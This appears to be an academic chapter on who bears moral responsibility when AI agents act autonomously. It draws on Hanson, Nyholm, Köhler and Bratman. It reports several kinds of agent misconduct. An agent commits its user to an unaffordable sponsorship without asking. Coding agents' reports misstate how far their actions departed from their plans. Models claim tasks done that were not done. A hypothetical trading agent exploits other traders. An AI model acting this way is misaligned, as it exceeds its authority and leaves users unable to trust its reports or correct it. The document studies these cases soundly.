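A user may feel that she is the author of her agent's actions even after she has stopped controlling it. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an unpublished anonymous draft, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades are so like hers that they feel like her own. Under pressure from competitors, the agent starts to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less informed traders. She may be able to see these trades, but she does not feel that she ought to stop them.

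The draft attributes this to how easily the agent's choices fit her intentions, and cites earlier experiments in which people's sense of agency depended on how fluently they selected an action. It predicts, but does not show, that with a highly personalised system the user's sense of agency will hold steady or rise as automation increases, and fall only later. If so, harmful behaviour could continue for some time before she overrides it.

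However, a user can build a tool and still not feel that she is the author of everything it produces. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, adding features such as external memory, scheduled wake-ups and tools. One of them had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website. She knew that she had programmed the wake-up, but said that what the companion did next "was something he decided at that moment". She also set up an e-mail tool so that the companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. She saw the companion's autonomy in its choice of what to do, which she had left open.

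The interviews do not refute the draft, because the two concern very different systems. Nine of the ten women interviewed regarded their companions as romantic partners, which gave them a reason to see the companions' choices as those of another being, while the investor's agent imitates the investor. All ten women also came from one social media platform.

The feeling of authorship cannot show that user and machine are one agent. Clark and Chalmers argue that what it feels like to retrieve a piece of information makes no difference to whether it is a belief, and the same reasoning applies to action. Otherwise, if two investors had identical AI agents and did equally little, one would have made the trades herself and the other would not, only because the first felt more at home with her agent. The feeling matters more for oversight, since a user who mistakes a harmful trade for her own good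 judgment may see it happen and not intervene. Seeing the machine as someone else does not guarantee vigilance either. One woman whom Feng and colleagues interviewed restricted her AI companion to read-only access only after it had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection.

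## The argument that every necessary part belongs to the agent

The research leader and her e-mail agent do not interact at three in the morning, so coupling cannot make them one agent then. Hanson's theory of extended agency does not require coupling. It requires only that the deed needed them both. Hanson (2004), in *The New Superorganic*, supported this broader idea of agency with a case study of automation in the legal profession, and *Beyond the Skin Bag* extends it to moral responsibility. The argument has four steps:

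1. Most deeds need several participants, some of them human and some not.
2. The agent of a deed is whatever carried it out, so it includes every participant that the deed needed.
3. Moral responsibility for a deed lies with its agent.
4. Moral responsibility therefore lies with the whole combination, and not only with its human members.

Hanson illustrates this with a murder. One conspirator provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, where the other runs the victim down with a car. Everyone would blame both conspirators, since neither could have done it alone, but they also needed the car. Hanson concludes that the two people and the car are responsible together. He reasons the same way about good deeds. When a toddler falls into a well, one rescuer goes down with a rope around her waist and the other pulls her and the child up. The rescue would have been impossible without the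 rope, so Hanson credits the rope along with the rescuers.

As with the library catalogue, Hanson does not hold the car or the rope responsible by itself, since only the people have the necessary awareness and choice. But he thinks responsibility also requires that the deed was done, and doing it took the whole combination. He requires the combination to include a human because intending to do something takes a will, and the human part is "the locus of the will".

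In a later chapter in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, edited by Kroes and Verbeek (2014), Hanson renames the view "composite agency". He still requires a human but is less careful about the machine, concluding that all the necessary elements share the responsibility, "both causal and moral". This may be why some readers think Hanson blames machines. Hakli and Mäkelä, for example, cite his 2009 paper for the view that robots could be partially responsible, although he denies in a footnote to that paper that nonhuman things are responsible in their own right.

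### Does autonomy make the contributions inseparable?

An opponent could accept that the car was part of what killed the victim but say that it was only a cause, while the conspirators were also morally responsible. Hanson replies that we can divide responsibility like this only if we can tell what each participant did. This is easy at the well, but he thinks it is much harder when computers make some of the decisions, a point he takes from Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers. They wrote in a 2005 paper that giving tasks to computer systems combines human and computer behaviour in a way that is "impossible to disaggregate in ascribing moral responsibility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites the same paper for a milder claim, that responsibility becomes harder to ascribe as systems become more complex.

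Autonomy therefore supports Hanson's argument, although it weakened the case for coupling. A system that learns may become very different from what its programmers built, without any further human input. His example is Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's computer simulation of evolution. Ray started with a digital creature of 80 instructions that copied itself, in an environment that favoured creatures using less processor time. Shorter creatures evolved, followed by parasites that exploited the larger ones. Some hosts became immune, and new parasites evolved that could overcome the immunity. Ray did not intervene and could not predict what would happen.

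Hanson applies this to Eurotransplant, a system that ranks patients in several European countries for donated organs and runs largely by itself. If it incorporated machine learning, he argues, we would eventually be unable to tell which part did what, and could then hold only the whole system responsible.

But although Ray could not predict what Tierra would produce, we can still separate his contribution from the program's. He wrote the first creature and set up its environment, and everything after that happened without him. If anything, his contribution is easier to identify than that of someone who keeps intervening, because he stopped at a known moment. His inability to predict the outcome matters if we want to blame the maker, as Matthias argued about the learning lift.

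We can extend this point to AI agents, which Hanson did not discuss. Suppose a programmer works all afternoon with a tool that suggests lines of code. She and the tool alternate every few seconds, and by evening she may not know whether a given function began as her idea or the tool's suggestion. If she instead gives an agent a request at six o'clock and reads the result the next morning, a good log will record her request and the time of each action the agent took. The agent has far more operational autonomy than the suggestion tool, but its contribution is easier to separate from hers.

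Suppose the research leader has told her e-mail agent to decline unimportant requests, and it turns down an invitation from the foundation that pays for her laboratory. The log shows that the rule was hers and that the agent judged the invitation unimportant. An investigator could also run the agent again on the same message with a clearer rule. We can't divide the refusal into 30% hers and 70% the agent's, because it needed both of them. But to assign blame we need to know what each of them did, not their percentages, just as with the two conspirators in Hanson's murder.

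*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats autonomy as the basis for tracing causes. Under its rule, no agent can make a promise on behalf of another, because each controls only its own behaviour. When one agent relies on another, its promise is conditional on the other's, and an investigator can trace these conditions along a chain of people and machines. Tracing these conditions shows who or what caused an outcome, but doesn't settle whether that participant can bear moral responsibility for it.

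A log also has to contain the right information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites Dignum's definition of transparency, which includes being able to inspect and reproduce the mechanisms an AI system uses to make decisions, so a list of sent messages would not be enough.

Even a complete log of the night would not cover the agent's training. If the agent misjudged the foundation's invitation because of what it learned from millions of documents and from the developer's adjustments, the log would not show how much each contributed. The inseparability argument therefore still partly holds, but mainly for the developer, the training data and the model. It gives us less reason to treat the research leader and her agent as one, although the idea of a composite agent was meant to include her.

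Hanson anticipates the reply that these are merely practical difficulties. He observes that genes, childhood, training and momentary impulse all affect what a person does, and that we could in principle try to sort out their effects, but in practice we hold the whole person responsible. He sees no reason to treat a mixture of people and computers differently, but there is one. A person we blame as a whole can understand the complaint, explain herself and change. The research leader and her e-mail agent can do this as a unit only if she does it for both of them.

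### When the human part is a single sentence

The murder also needed petrol, a road, gravity and oxygen. Hanson leaves out inconsequential parts, such as the make and year of the car, and parts that are always there, such as gravity. Without some such limit, the agent of every deed would include most of the world. But he does not say how to measure whether a part is consequential. His examples do not require a measure, because the people in them clearly play a consequential part by driving, climbing or pulling.

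An AI agent makes the question harder to avoid. Suppose the research leader types "Deal with my mail while I'm away" and the agent sends four hundred replies over the next month. She has done very little of the work. If we leave her out for that reason, what remains of the combination has no human member. Hanson's theory does not assign responsibility to a machine by itself, so nobody and nothing would be responsible for the replies.

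A better measure of a part is the difference it made. The murder would have been much the same with last year's model of the car, but without the research leader's one-sentence instruction the AI agent would have sent no replies. By this measure she still counts as part of the hybrid agent. But how much difference she made depends on which action we ask about. Her instruction largely explains why her mail was answered at all, but does little to explain why the AI agent told a colleague that his draft was not worth her time.

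This choice of deed matters because, in Hanson's theory, each deed defines its own agent, a combination that forms for a particular activity and dissolves when it is finished. If the month's correspondence is one deed, the research leader is clearly part of the agent that did it. If each reply is a separate deed, there were four hundred agents, and her sentence was in the background of them all, so it looks more like gravity than like the driver of the car.

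An AI agent may also continue to operate after its owner dies, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out. Her request would still be among the causes of each new reply, but the combination of human and machine would no longer have a living human to supply its will. An executor, like the human secretary, is a separate agent, so comparing the machine to an executor carrying out her wishes would not show that she and the machine form one agent.

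Hanson could reasonably amend the argument to say that the research leader always counts as part of the agent, however short her request, because she is the only participant with a will. She would then belong to the agent because of what she can know and intend, rather than because she was necessary to the deed. Individualists give nearly the same reason for holding only people responsible.

### Is being necessary enough?

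The best-known objection to Hanson predates his 2009 paper. In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson (2008) treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, on the consequentialist ground that results are what matter morally. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere (2008) replied in the same journal issue, arguing in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that consequentialism does not support this conclusion. An object may be causally necessary for a bad outcome without being morally responsible for it. A consequentialist can agree that the victim would have lived if there had been no car and still have no reason to blame the car.

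Hanson calls his 2009 paper a second attempt at the subject and cites Giere's reply. In the paper, he assigns responsibility to the combination as a whole and denies that the nonhuman parts have any of their own, which avoids blaming the car. But he still uses causal necessity to decide what belongs to the responsible whole, and that test includes too much. In the murder case, the plan works only because the victim chases the first conspirator into the street. The victim's running is as necessary to the murder as the car is, so by the same reasoning he is part of the agent responsible for his own death.

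Hanson could answer that the victim undergoes the deed rather than doing it. That is surely true, but we cannot learn it by asking what was necessary for the deed. We must already know what distinguishes doing something from undergoing it, and intention and control are the natural candidates. The e-mail agent presents the same problem, because the colleague whose message arrived at three in the morning was necessary to the rude reply, yet no one would hold him partly responsible for being insulted.

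The claim that responsibility lies with the agent also faces a difficulty. Almost everyone accepts it when agents are people who know what they are doing. But Hanson acknowledges that "responsibility" has a different meaning in his theory, and he describes the change as a paradigm shift. If the meaning has changed, he cannot rely on agreement about the ordinary meaning and has to give a reason for adopting the new one.

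Hanson defends joint responsibility partly because it fits certain everyday judgments better. In his example, a girl learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car and eventually becomes President, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows enormously, although he supposes that she is equally careful throughout. He explains the growth by saying that the woman with a bicycle, the woman with a car and the woman with nuclear weapons are three different agents. But an individualist can explain it just as easily by saying that the same woman has a greater duty of care when she can do more damage and knows it.

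Evidence about how people judge AI also counts against him. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a person and an AI system share responsibility in a morally ambiguous case, people shift responsibility from the AI to the human. They do so because they see the AI as less autonomous, given the role they expect it to play in an organisation. At present, people seem to blame the human in the team rather than the team as a whole, though this may change once they are used to agents that work alone.

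Hanson has a better reply to the objection that nobody punishes machines. A court decides whether someone is guilty before it considers the punishment, so being punishable cannot be what makes someone responsible. Some penalties also break up the combination of a person and an object, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence or a parent takes a misused toy away from a child. Withdrawing an AI agent's access to its owner's mailbox would be a similar penalty. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, calls this a valuable insight but points out that only the human suffers from the separation, since the car does not care whether anyone drives it.

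Heersmink thinks a person and a tool can form a composite agent when the tool is so well integrated that the person no longer has to think about using it. Even then, he holds only the person responsible. When Apple's new map program sent drivers onto an airport taxiway in Alaska in 2012, he argues, we could blame the program's designers and, to some degree, drivers who followed it without question, but not the program itself. So we could accept Hanson's account of who acts and still reject his account of who is responsible.

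### Three-part agency and the Volkswagen case

Johnson, whose remark with Powers about inseparable tasks supports Hanson's argument, separates agency from responsibility in her later work. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) distinguish three kinds of agency. An artefact has causal agency if it helps bring something about. A person has intentional agency, because her intentions start the chain of causes. Triadic agency belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact together. The user delegates a goal to the designer, who makes an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact does its part of the work. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, not necessarily the person who later operates it.

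The argument's main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. The software switched on equipment that reduced emissions during the test and switched it off on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's managers said that the engineers had decided to use this "defeat device" when they realised that the engines could not otherwise meet the standard.

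In Johnson and Verdicchio's analysis, the managers were the user, the engineers were the designer and the software was the artefact. All three were part of the agency that produced the fraud, but only the people can be responsible. This includes the managers even if their story is true, because they set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report that the goals could not be met.

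Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI. The managers tell it to get the car through the test without making it more expensive, and the AI writes the same kind of software. In 2018 this was a thought experiment, but programmers now routinely give coding agents a goal and let them write the program. In their view, the AI has only causal agency, so it cannot be malicious or negligent. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore look at how the AI was created, which involves another triad that includes human designers.

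| Case | User | Designer | Artefact | Where to look for responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud of 2015 | Volkswagen's managers | Its engineers | The defeat device | The managers and engineers |
| An AI designs the software | The managers | The AI | The defeat device | The managers, and whoever built the AI |
| People build that AI | The managers | Human software engineers | The tools they use | The managers and software engineers |
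| A superintelligence sets its own goal | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | The people who earlier delegated goals to AI without adequate limits |

In the case where an AI designs the software, we can ask what people requested and what they overlooked. The managers may have wanted a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. The software engineers may have ignored an instruction to keep it within the law, or never asked whether it would be used where the law mattered. Similarly, we can ask whether the research leader gave her e-mail agent suitable limits and whether its developer built it to respect them. The answers do not depend on how long her request was.

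This account keeps the most plausible part of Hanson's, that people and artefacts produce many outcomes together, without having to explain how a rope could share responsibility. It also still applies when there is no longer a composite agent. The superintelligence in the last case acts without any human member, so it could not be responsible under Hanson's theory, but Johnson and Verdicchio would trace its history back to people.

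Johnson and Verdicchio assign responsibility only to people because they regard it as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it should fall on those who can make harm less likely. That is a good reason to give managers and developers duties, but it does not show that one of them is to blame for every harm. Suppose the managers had forbidden illegal solutions, the engineers had tested the AI thoroughly, and it had still produced a defeat device that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Johnson and Verdicchio mention strict liability, under which Volkswagen could have to pay even if nobody there had been negligent. The victims would have someone to claim from, but Matthias's question of who was morally responsible for that device would remain open.

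## Human goals, human supervision and acting together

Johnson and Verdicchio look for the people responsible by asking who delegated a goal. Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, also asks who is supervising the work. In his view, a machine that pursues someone else's goal under human supervision is collaborating with the people involved rather than acting on its own.

Nyholm starts from two accidents in 2016. In February one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their systems. It would be hard to explain why Google was responsible in one case and the customer in the other if the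 cars had been acting alone. Treating the cars as acting with someone lets us ask who that was in each case.

### Four grades of agency

Nyholm distinguishes four grades of agency by what an agent can do. The second includes the first, and the third includes the second. An agent has basic agency if it pursues a goal based on how it represents its surroundings. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue the goal, like the rules of a sport. Supervised agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over. A responsible agent must be able to understand criticism of its actions and either defend or change them. Responsible agents are on a more equal footing because they owe one another justifications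 and cannot simply give orders.

A self-driving car reaches the third grade of agency, but only in traffic. It uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to drive to a destination, it follows traffic rules, and a driver or the company's engineers can overrule it. It cannot discuss its reasons. A small child also reaches the third grade but not yet the fourth, and does so in many more areas of life.

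The research leader's e-mail agent is harder to classify than the car. If she asks why it declined an invitation, it will give a reason, and if she objects, it will apologise and decline fewer invitations. That looks like the fourth grade of agency, at least if we judge only by function. Nyholm could reply that the agent does not understand the criticism, or that the reason it gives may not be why it declined. But he would then need to say what understanding involves beyond responding appropriately, which he did not need to do for cars.

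### The gardening child and the bank robbery

Supervised agency can be individual or collaborative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting individually, because she started the game because she wanted to, although her parents could stop her. If a parent asks her to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency, meaning that the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work.

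He argues that the car resembles the child with the rake. The traveller chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how the car should treat safety and traffic rules. These people also supervise the car and would stop or correct it if they disliked its driving. The car therefore acts together with them. By the same reasoning, a military robot collaborates with the officers whose strategic goals it serves.

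Nyholm uses the example of a bank robbery to work out who is responsible. An adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We hold only the adult responsible, so a person can do very little of the work and still be the one responsible for it.

Nyholm applies this to four cases. Someone who travels in a car on autopilot, watches the road and would take over when necessary is responsible, much as Tesla claimed. If the makers monitor the car and regularly update it to suit their own view of good driving, they are the main people responsible. An officer who sets a robot's goals, and would stop using it if it failed to serve them, is responsible for what it does. If the robot's designers also keep adjusting it until the officers are satisfied, we have to ask which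 of these people is most responsible. Nyholm says we could doubt that anyone is responsible only if the robot appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere.

Supervision means different things in these cases, however. Only the driver has to pay attention while the machine is acting, and might prevent a crash. The officer only has to notice poor results, perhaps after the robot has killed someone, and the engineers may send their update weeks later.

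In a variation on the gardening example, the parent asks the child to rake the leaves, goes to work and comes home in the evening. The goal is still the parent's, and the parent could phone a neighbour and ask them to stop the child. But it is more natural to say that the child raked the leaves for the parent than that they raked them together, so the parent's presence was much of the reason for saying that they acted together in the original example. Yet if the child breaks a neighbour's window with the rake, we would still blame the parent for leaving her alone with it, so the parent's absence reduces their responsibility less than it reduces the collaboration.

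### Nyholm's five questions after a day alone

Nyholm suggests five questions about control, preferences and knowledge, rather than a formula, for deciding which human is most responsible. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too. Suppose the research leader spends a Saturday in the mountains without a phone signal while her agent deals with her mail.

| Nyholm's question | Driver watching a car on autopilot | E-mail agent on Saturday |
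|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The driver | Nobody while it runs; the research leader reads the results on Sunday |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | She started it but cannot reach it; the developer could shut down the service |
| Whose preferences about how to do the job does it follow? | Mostly the maker's | Hers where her rules apply, and otherwise those the developer trained into it |
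| Who is better placed to observe it? | The driver | The developer, if it monitors its agents |
| Who understands, at least broadly, how it works? | The maker, and the driver to some extent | The developer, and the research leader to some extent |

If she had been at her desk, she would have been the answer to the first, second and fourth questions. Because she is out on Saturday, the developer is a better answer to most of them, even though the agent, her instructions and the messages are the same in both cases.

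It is more plausible that she and the developer share responsibility than that hers has passed to the developer. She would answer for giving the agent this job and this much access, and the developer for how it tends to behave in situations her rules don't cover. She chose to go out of reach and leave the agent running with access to her mailbox, and, as with Nyholm's randomising device, her lack of control does not by itself excuse her. The developer may know nothing about her correspondence, and may have promised not to read it.

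Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from American law. A client who specifies only the result and leaves the methods to an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, whereas an employer who controls the methods is. Yao applies this to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

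Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means, so Yao compares him to the contractor's client. If the agent could make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation, the company that built or supplied it may be liable. Heyneman's share of the liability would grow if he had knowingly authorised the agent to sign contracts.

The comparison is less favourable to users than it looks. We can excuse the client partly because the contractor is a person who can be sued instead. An AI agent cannot be sued, so Yao holds the developer liable, as someone who equipped the contractor with dangerous tools. That may well be the right policy, but it needs its own defence, because the user's lack of control does not show that the developer had control.

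Another difficulty is that the five questions may have five different answers. de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, imagines a car that one person can stop, another can update and a third is best placed to observe, while it drives in the style a fourth prefers. The car may also take part in two collaborations at once, one with its owner, who wants groceries, and one with the company that programs it, which wants to provide a service. The owner and the company are not collaborating with each other. If the car crashes on the way to the shop, neither is in command of the whole undertaking.

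Nyholm admits that such cases are hard and does not try to settle them. De Jong thinks they can leave a gap in responsibility even after we have identified everyone involved. Tracing the harm to particular people may be impossible in practice, especially if several groups wrote the software, and blaming everyone a little may not add up to the blame the harm seems to call for. Tracing the harm is a serious problem for an AI agent, which may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's e-mail service. The worry that shared blame will fall short is weaker, since both conspirators in Hanson's murder example can be fully to blame.

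Nyholm also limits his account to systems that people can control, at least indirectly, and can stop or update. He accepts that people might lose control of advanced robots, that we could not then regard the robots as collaborating with us, and that there could be genuine responsibility gaps.

The agent that works through Saturday is within this limit in principle, since the developer can stop it and the research leader can change its rules on Sunday. But as de Jong points out, Matthias could agree that someone can stop a learning machine and still say that doing so is sometimes unrealistic. A machine may be too fast, or know too much that its supervisor does not. The research leader's agent may likewise send many bad replies before anyone who could stop it notices.

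### Köhler's objection

Köhler accepts that self-driving cars have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the examples, but he denies that supervising something amounts to acting together with it. Two people who happen to walk down the street side by side are not going for a walk together, however closely one of them watches the other. Philosophers of action generally agree that acting together requires a shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is.

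According to Margaret Gilbert, people who share an intention have made a commitment that obliges each of them to do their part and entitles each to have the others do theirs. If you and I are walking together and I wander off without a word, you can complain. These obligations need not be moral ones, but Köhler argues that only a being with the capacities of a moral agent could be subject to them, because whoever breaks them is open to criticism. A minimal agent could therefore never share an intention. This is awkward for Nyholm, who cites Gilbert when he introduces collaborative agency.

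John Searle holds that each participant must have a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He thinks we-intentions are biological and cannot be analysed into anything simpler, such as what each walker individually intends. The biological requirement rules out computers as they are now built. Köhler adds that dropping this requirement would not help Nyholm, because if we-intentions have no simpler parts, we have no informative test for whether a car has one.

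Michael Bratman's account is more promising for machines, because it builds shared intention out of ordinary individual intentions. Suppose Anna and Ben are going for a walk. On Bratman's account, they share the intention to do so if and only if:

1. Anna intends that they go for a walk, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it in accordance with and because of both these intentions, and by way of sub-plans that mesh.
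3. All this is common knowledge between them: both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

Two sub-plans mesh if there is some way to carry out both. Anna may want to pass the bakery while Ben wants to be home by six. Their sub-plans differ, but they mesh if some route past the bakery is short enough.

Köhler applies these conditions to a passenger who tells a self-driving car to take her home. The car may then intend to drive to her address, in whatever sense a car can intend anything, while she intends to use the car to get there. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home, so the first condition fails. The second and third also fail because they refer back to the first. The car still does everything she wants from it under her supervision, so supervised agency is not sufficient for acting together.

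One might object that Bratman has equals in mind, whereas Nyholm is describing a hierarchy. Köhler answers with the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, in which Anna and Ben must still share an intention, but one of them also has authority over the other in the matter. If Anna is in charge, she intends Ben to adopt her orders as sub-plans and to adjust the rest of his plans to fit. Ben intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge. This explains how a foreman and a bricklayer can build a wall together. But the extension keeps Bratman's first condition, which the passenger and her car do not meet. Shapiro prefers a weaker theory, in which the participants only have to accept a shared plan, and Köhler replies that the car need not accept one.

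The objection succeeds against Nyholm's inference from supervision to collaboration, but it does not show that people and machines never collaborate. Köhler expects that most AI systems will not need to collaborate, because their users only want a service. In a footnote, however, he leaves open the possibility that a suitably built system could meet Bratman's conditions.

The same argument also excludes some cases involving children. A girl who rakes leaves because her father told her to may intend only to rake the leaves. If she doesn't think of the two of them as gardening together, she fails Bratman's first condition, as the car does. Köhler would accept this, since he thinks that even the adult bank robber uses the child as an instrument. But anyone who finds it obvious that father and daughter are gardening together has a reason to look for a less demanding account.

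### AI agents that plan

Köhler's examples are cars, whose plans consist of little more than a route. AI agents plan much more elaborately, and planning is central to Bratman's view of intention. He distinguishes intending something from merely wanting it. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* explains, an intention is a commitment to a course of action, so someone who has formed one no longer weighs every option at every moment. Yao adds that a rational agent's intentions have to fit its beliefs and one another. They should be stable enough to coordinate its later actions, but open to revision when it learns something new.

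Engineers build AI agents on a similar pattern. According to *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025), an agent's intentions are structured plans and queued tool calls, which it keeps while conditions hold and may drop or replace when they change. A filter controls which possible goals become plans, for instance by requiring a person's approval. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an early example, the simulated inhabitants of a town called Smallville. A program feeds each character's important memories of the day to a language model, which writes a detailed plan for the next day and can revise it. If a state counts as an intention because of its function, as Köhler assumes, such plans are better candidates for intentions than anything in a car.

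The content of a plan also matters. Suppose a programmer and a coding agent are rebuilding a database. In the agent's plan, she chooses between two designs, the agent then moves the data, and she tests the result. The plan covers both participants, and the agent waits for her choice before continuing. If she changes her mind about the design, it revises its own steps to match. This is much closer to Bratman's first two conditions than following a route is. Shapiro's version fits even better because it requires only that the subordinate adopt orders as sub-plans and adjust to them, which is a large part of what we want AI agents to do.

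In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. They sorted the agents' stated plans, logged actions and final reports into six types of activity, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared them. They could recover a stated plan in 2,646 sessions, fewer than half. In the sessions they could compare, the reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the actions, but they became relatively closer to the plan as the agent's actions departed from it.

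An agent can reasonably depart from a plan when it finds a better way, as people do, but a partner should mention the change. The reports in this study referred to only about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Short reports are often sensible, as nobody wants a colleague to list every file they opened. The reports' drift towards the original plan is more worrying, because it is greatest when the developer most needs to learn that something changed. This drift undermines Bratman's third condition, since the developer may keep fitting her plans to sub-plans that the agent has dropped.

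An agent's promises are also weak evidence of what it intends. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave AI models 293 requests, such as one for a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. Some set-ups included a scheduler, a memory or a way to contact human staff, while others gave the model no means of acting later. In 45.9% of their responses, four small open models with no tools and no information about their situation promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

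GPT-6.1 Sol did better mainly by declining or asking questions. Every model sometimes had a suitable tool and promised to use it later, but did not make the call needed to keep the promise. In Bratman's terms, these models expressed a commitment without forming an intention, because nothing they did would affect what happened the next morning. We should therefore check an agent's scheduled tasks, not just its reply, to find out whether it intends to send a reminder.

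Yao thinks current AI systems do not share intentions with anyone, because they have no we-intentions or normative commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. But they behave enough like partners to create a "functional illusion" of cooperation, which leads users to trust them more and watch them less. Someone who accepts a functional theory of mind will ask why a plan that does everything a shared plan should do is an illusion, and Yao's discussion of Bratman does not answer this. The warning about misplaced trust is sound on either theory. Heyneman may have thought that he and his agent had the same plan for Davos, but his plan did not include a sponsorship he could not afford. A careless human assistant might also have failed to ask him first, but a partner who cared whether their sub-plans meshed would have asked.

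### The human's half of a shared intention

Bratman's conditions for shared intention apply to the human as well as the machine. The research leader went to the mountains to avoid dealing with her mail. She intends the agent to answer it without her, not that they answer it together, so they share no intention. An agent that planned better would not change this, because it would only make it easier for her to be away.

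The programmer with the database does not have to be awake while the agent works. She chooses a design in the afternoon, the agent moves the data while she sleeps, and she tests the result in the morning. Two people painting a house together still intend to paint it together when one of them is asleep. Bratman's account does not require either partner to watch the other, so a shared intention can continue overnight, unlike tight coupling or the kind of supervision a driver provides.

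| Bratman's condition | Passenger and self-driving car | Research leader and e-mail agent on Saturday | Programmer and coding agent overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do it together | Neither has to | She intends the agent to do it without her | She does, and so does the agent if its plan for both of them counts as an intention |
| Each intends to act on both intentions, with sub-plans that mesh | The car accepts a destination, but there is no joint plan | The agent fits its replies to her rules, but she has no part of her own to fit | Each changes their part when the other does |
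| Common knowledge | There is no shared intention to know about | She knows its task, but they have no shared intention | Possible through the written plan, if the agent keeps it accurate |

Autonomy therefore affects the two links in opposite ways. The longer an agent works without direction, the less anyone supervises it. But the ability to plan, which lets it work alone for so long, also makes it a better potential partner. Whether it becomes one depends on what is left for the human to do. If the programmer also asks the agent to choose the design and test the result, its abilities stay the same, but the partnership ends because she no longer has a part in the work.

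### Junior partners

Some philosophers think that Bratman asks for too much. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that the usual theories describe sophisticated adults and leave out much of what children and animals do together. They first criticize Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can have a belief or desire in isolation. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, you must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids can be poured, and much else. In his view, a creature without such a network of beliefs would not be acting intentionally.

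Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without the conceptual resources that Davidson requires. His view would also require a sudden leap from having no intentions to having a complete system of them, both in evolution and in the life of each child. *Cooperation cognition and the elusive role of joint agency* similarly concludes that some forms of joint action do not need complex cognition. Strasser and Wilby also argue, against Searle, that the way living things realise agency may be only one of several. These replies remove reasons for ruling out machines in advance, but they do not show that a machine has whatever allows an infant to join in a game.

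Strasser and Wilby propose treating an AI system as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. It may be so good at choosing means that its human partner can leave that choice entirely to the system, but it cannot compare or reconsider the goals it serves. They see this as an obstacle to ordinary joint action, in which both partners have to intend the end. For example, if you make hollandaise sauce with someone who is helping only because a chef is pointing a gun at him, you are not really collaborating.

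But an end that someone else chose can still be one's own. An employee can fully intend to finish a report that her manager asked for, and she is not in the position of the man at gunpoint. It has also become harder to distinguish means from ends. When an AI agent writes its own research questions, they are means to answering its user's request but ends for everything it does afterwards. So Strasser and Wilby's description is more accurate for the overall goal than for the many smaller goals below it.

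Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, consider a category between using a tool and interacting socially. They suggest that future language models might be "junior participants" in joint actions where the partners have unequal abilities. Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, argues that the partners in such an action would need to be able to anticipate each other, exchange information about the situation and have some sense of commitment. They need not have the same abilities, and in the most minimal case only the human feels committed.

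This would count the programmer and her coding agent as acting together without settling whether the agent's plans are real intentions. The case is weaker for the research leader and her agent, because on Saturday the agent is exchanging information with her correspondents and anticipating their replies, not hers. If it arranges a meeting with a colleague, the colleague is more plausibly its partner in doing so than she is.

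Letting commitment be one-sided also carries a risk. Yao treats a user's mistaken belief that she has a committed partner as a source of harm, whereas Strasser allows a commitment on the human side alone to help make the action joint. People also feel loyal to old cars and expect them to start in the morning, so Strasser's category can exclude cars only if it relies mainly on the machine's ability to anticipate its partner.

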